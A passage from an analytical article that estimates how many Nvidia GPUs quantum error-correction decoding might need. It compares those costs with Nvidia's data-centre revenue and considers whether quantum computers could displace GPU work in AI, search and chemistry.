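### Logical gates could need many more

This estimate covers only idle qubits. For gates performed by lattice surgery, Chamberland and colleagues say that decoding the merged patches in parallel "may require hundreds of thousands" of GPUs. They don't show the calculation or specify a program, so the figure gives only a rough idea of the scale.

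By the paper's figures, processing blocks in batches of 64 instead of one at a time would cut the number of GPUs about eightfold, but each answer would take about ten times as long. Batches that large would suit parts of a program that can wait, but not T gates that hold up everything after them.

Cultivation could reduce the number further. Rojas writes that traditional distillation takes up 90% to 95% of a quantum computer's physical qubits. If so, a method that needs a tenth as many would shrink the machine by more than 80% and eliminate most of the decoding for those qubits. The JUPITER run therefore supports a technique that could lower later demand for GPUs. Nvidia may still benefit, since a smaller machine is easier to build and more customers could afford one.

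### Comparing the estimates with Nvidia's revenue

At an assumed price of $50,000 per GPU, including its share of the rack, the 850 to 1,430 GPUs for 1,000 stored logical qubits would cost $43 million to $72 million. Nvidia's data-centre business currently brings in that much revenue in about an hour to an hour and a half. At the higher estimate of 4,300 GPUs, the cost would be $215 million, or between four and five hours of revenue. By comparison, the Australian company Sharon AI alone plans to install up to 68,000 Nvidia GPUs for AI, according to 24/7 Wall St.

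Nvidia would have to equip roughly 20 to 100 quantum computers every year, each with 881,000 physical qubits, to add 1% to its current data-centre revenue, or about $4.3 billion a year. No machine of this size exists. IBM's Nighthawk has 120 physical qubits, and IonQ's Superion 256 has 256.

Spending on GPUs for simulation could reach a similar amount sooner. If ten laboratories each bought as many GPUs as the JUPITER run used, at the same assumed price, they would spend about $4.1 billion, or just under 1% of a year's data-centre revenue. But they probably wouldn't buy that many for quantum simulation alone, or replace them every year.

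Only the largest estimate for lattice surgery would make a visible difference to Nvidia. At $50,000 each, the 200,000 GPUs for a single quantum computer would cost $10 billion, nearly as much as Resonance expects the whole market to be worth in 2030. A customer would have good reason to choose a cheaper decoder, a denser code or slower qubits instead, so the number of GPUs a design could use is not a good forecast of how many Nvidia will sell.

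These comparisons support the analysts who see quantum computing as too small to matter to Nvidia's sales this decade. They don't rule out a larger market later or measure the value of being established in the field before it grows. Nvidia can afford to wait because it spends little on quantum computing compared with what it earns from AI.

### Could quantum computers take work away from GPUs?

The opposite worry is that quantum computers will become so powerful that customers need fewer GPUs. Whether this happens depends on the task.

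AI, the most important task for Nvidia, is one of the least suitable for a quantum computer because it processes huge amounts of ordinary data. If a machine with 1,000 logical qubits could load one bit into each qubit every 21 microseconds, about the time a basic operation between distance-21 patches takes, loading one terabyte would take nearly two days. A GB300 GPU reads about 8 terabytes per second from its own memory. Reading results out of the quantum computer would also be slow, since each run of the program would give at most 1,000 bits. Campus Technology describes a similar division of work in current hybrid projects, where AI handles the data-intensive tasks and quantum computers tackle specific subproblems.

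Searching and optimisation need less data, but the known quantum advantage is often too small. Grover's algorithm, the standard quantum search method, finds the right answer among N candidates in about √N steps, while a conventional computer may have to check nearly all of them. But each quantum step is much slower. If checking a candidate takes 500 T gates in a row and each has to wait 20 microseconds for the decoder, one step takes 10 milliseconds, while a GPU might check a billion candidates per second.

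With these numbers, the quantum computer overtakes one GPU only on problems that take both more than a day. It overtakes 1,000 GPUs working in parallel only on problems that take more than about three years. Some optimisation problems may have a structure that allows a bigger quantum speed-up, but for a general search, adding GPUs would usually be the better choice.

Quantum computers would have an enormous advantage in breaking RSA encryption, but using them for this would displace almost no GPU work. Nobody runs large GPU clusters to break 2,048-bit keys, because even the best conventional methods would take far too long. The quantum computer's decoders might even need some GPUs.

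Quantum computers are most likely to replace GPUs in chemistry and materials science. A quantum computer can represent the electrons in a molecule directly, without the doubling of memory that limits a GPU simulation. The circuit that occupied up to 1,024 GPUs in Osaka would need a little over 40 logical qubits. Decoding for those qubits would take roughly 40 to 180 GPUs on a superconducting machine, at one to four GPUs per logical qubit, and perhaps one GPU on a neutral-atom machine. The quantum computer's running time would also matter, but for exact simulations of this kind, it would probably replace more GPUs than it needed.

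That would remove only a small part of the GPU work in these fields. Most chemists use approximate methods rather than simulating quantum circuits. These methods are accurate enough for many molecules and run well on conventional computers. A quantum computer would be most useful where they fail, for example in some catalysts and magnetic materials whose electrons interact strongly. Researchers would still use conventional computers to choose the molecules, prepare the calculation and analyse the results.

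For now, GPUs face more competition from other conventional chips than from quantum processors. The decoding work described above could run on FPGAs instead, or on the Groq chips that Nvidia now proposes for fast machines. If customers chose Groq chips, demand for GPUs would fall but Nvidia would still make the sale. If they chose AMD's FPGAs, as IBM and PsiQuantum have for some of their decoders, Nvidia would lose the sale too.
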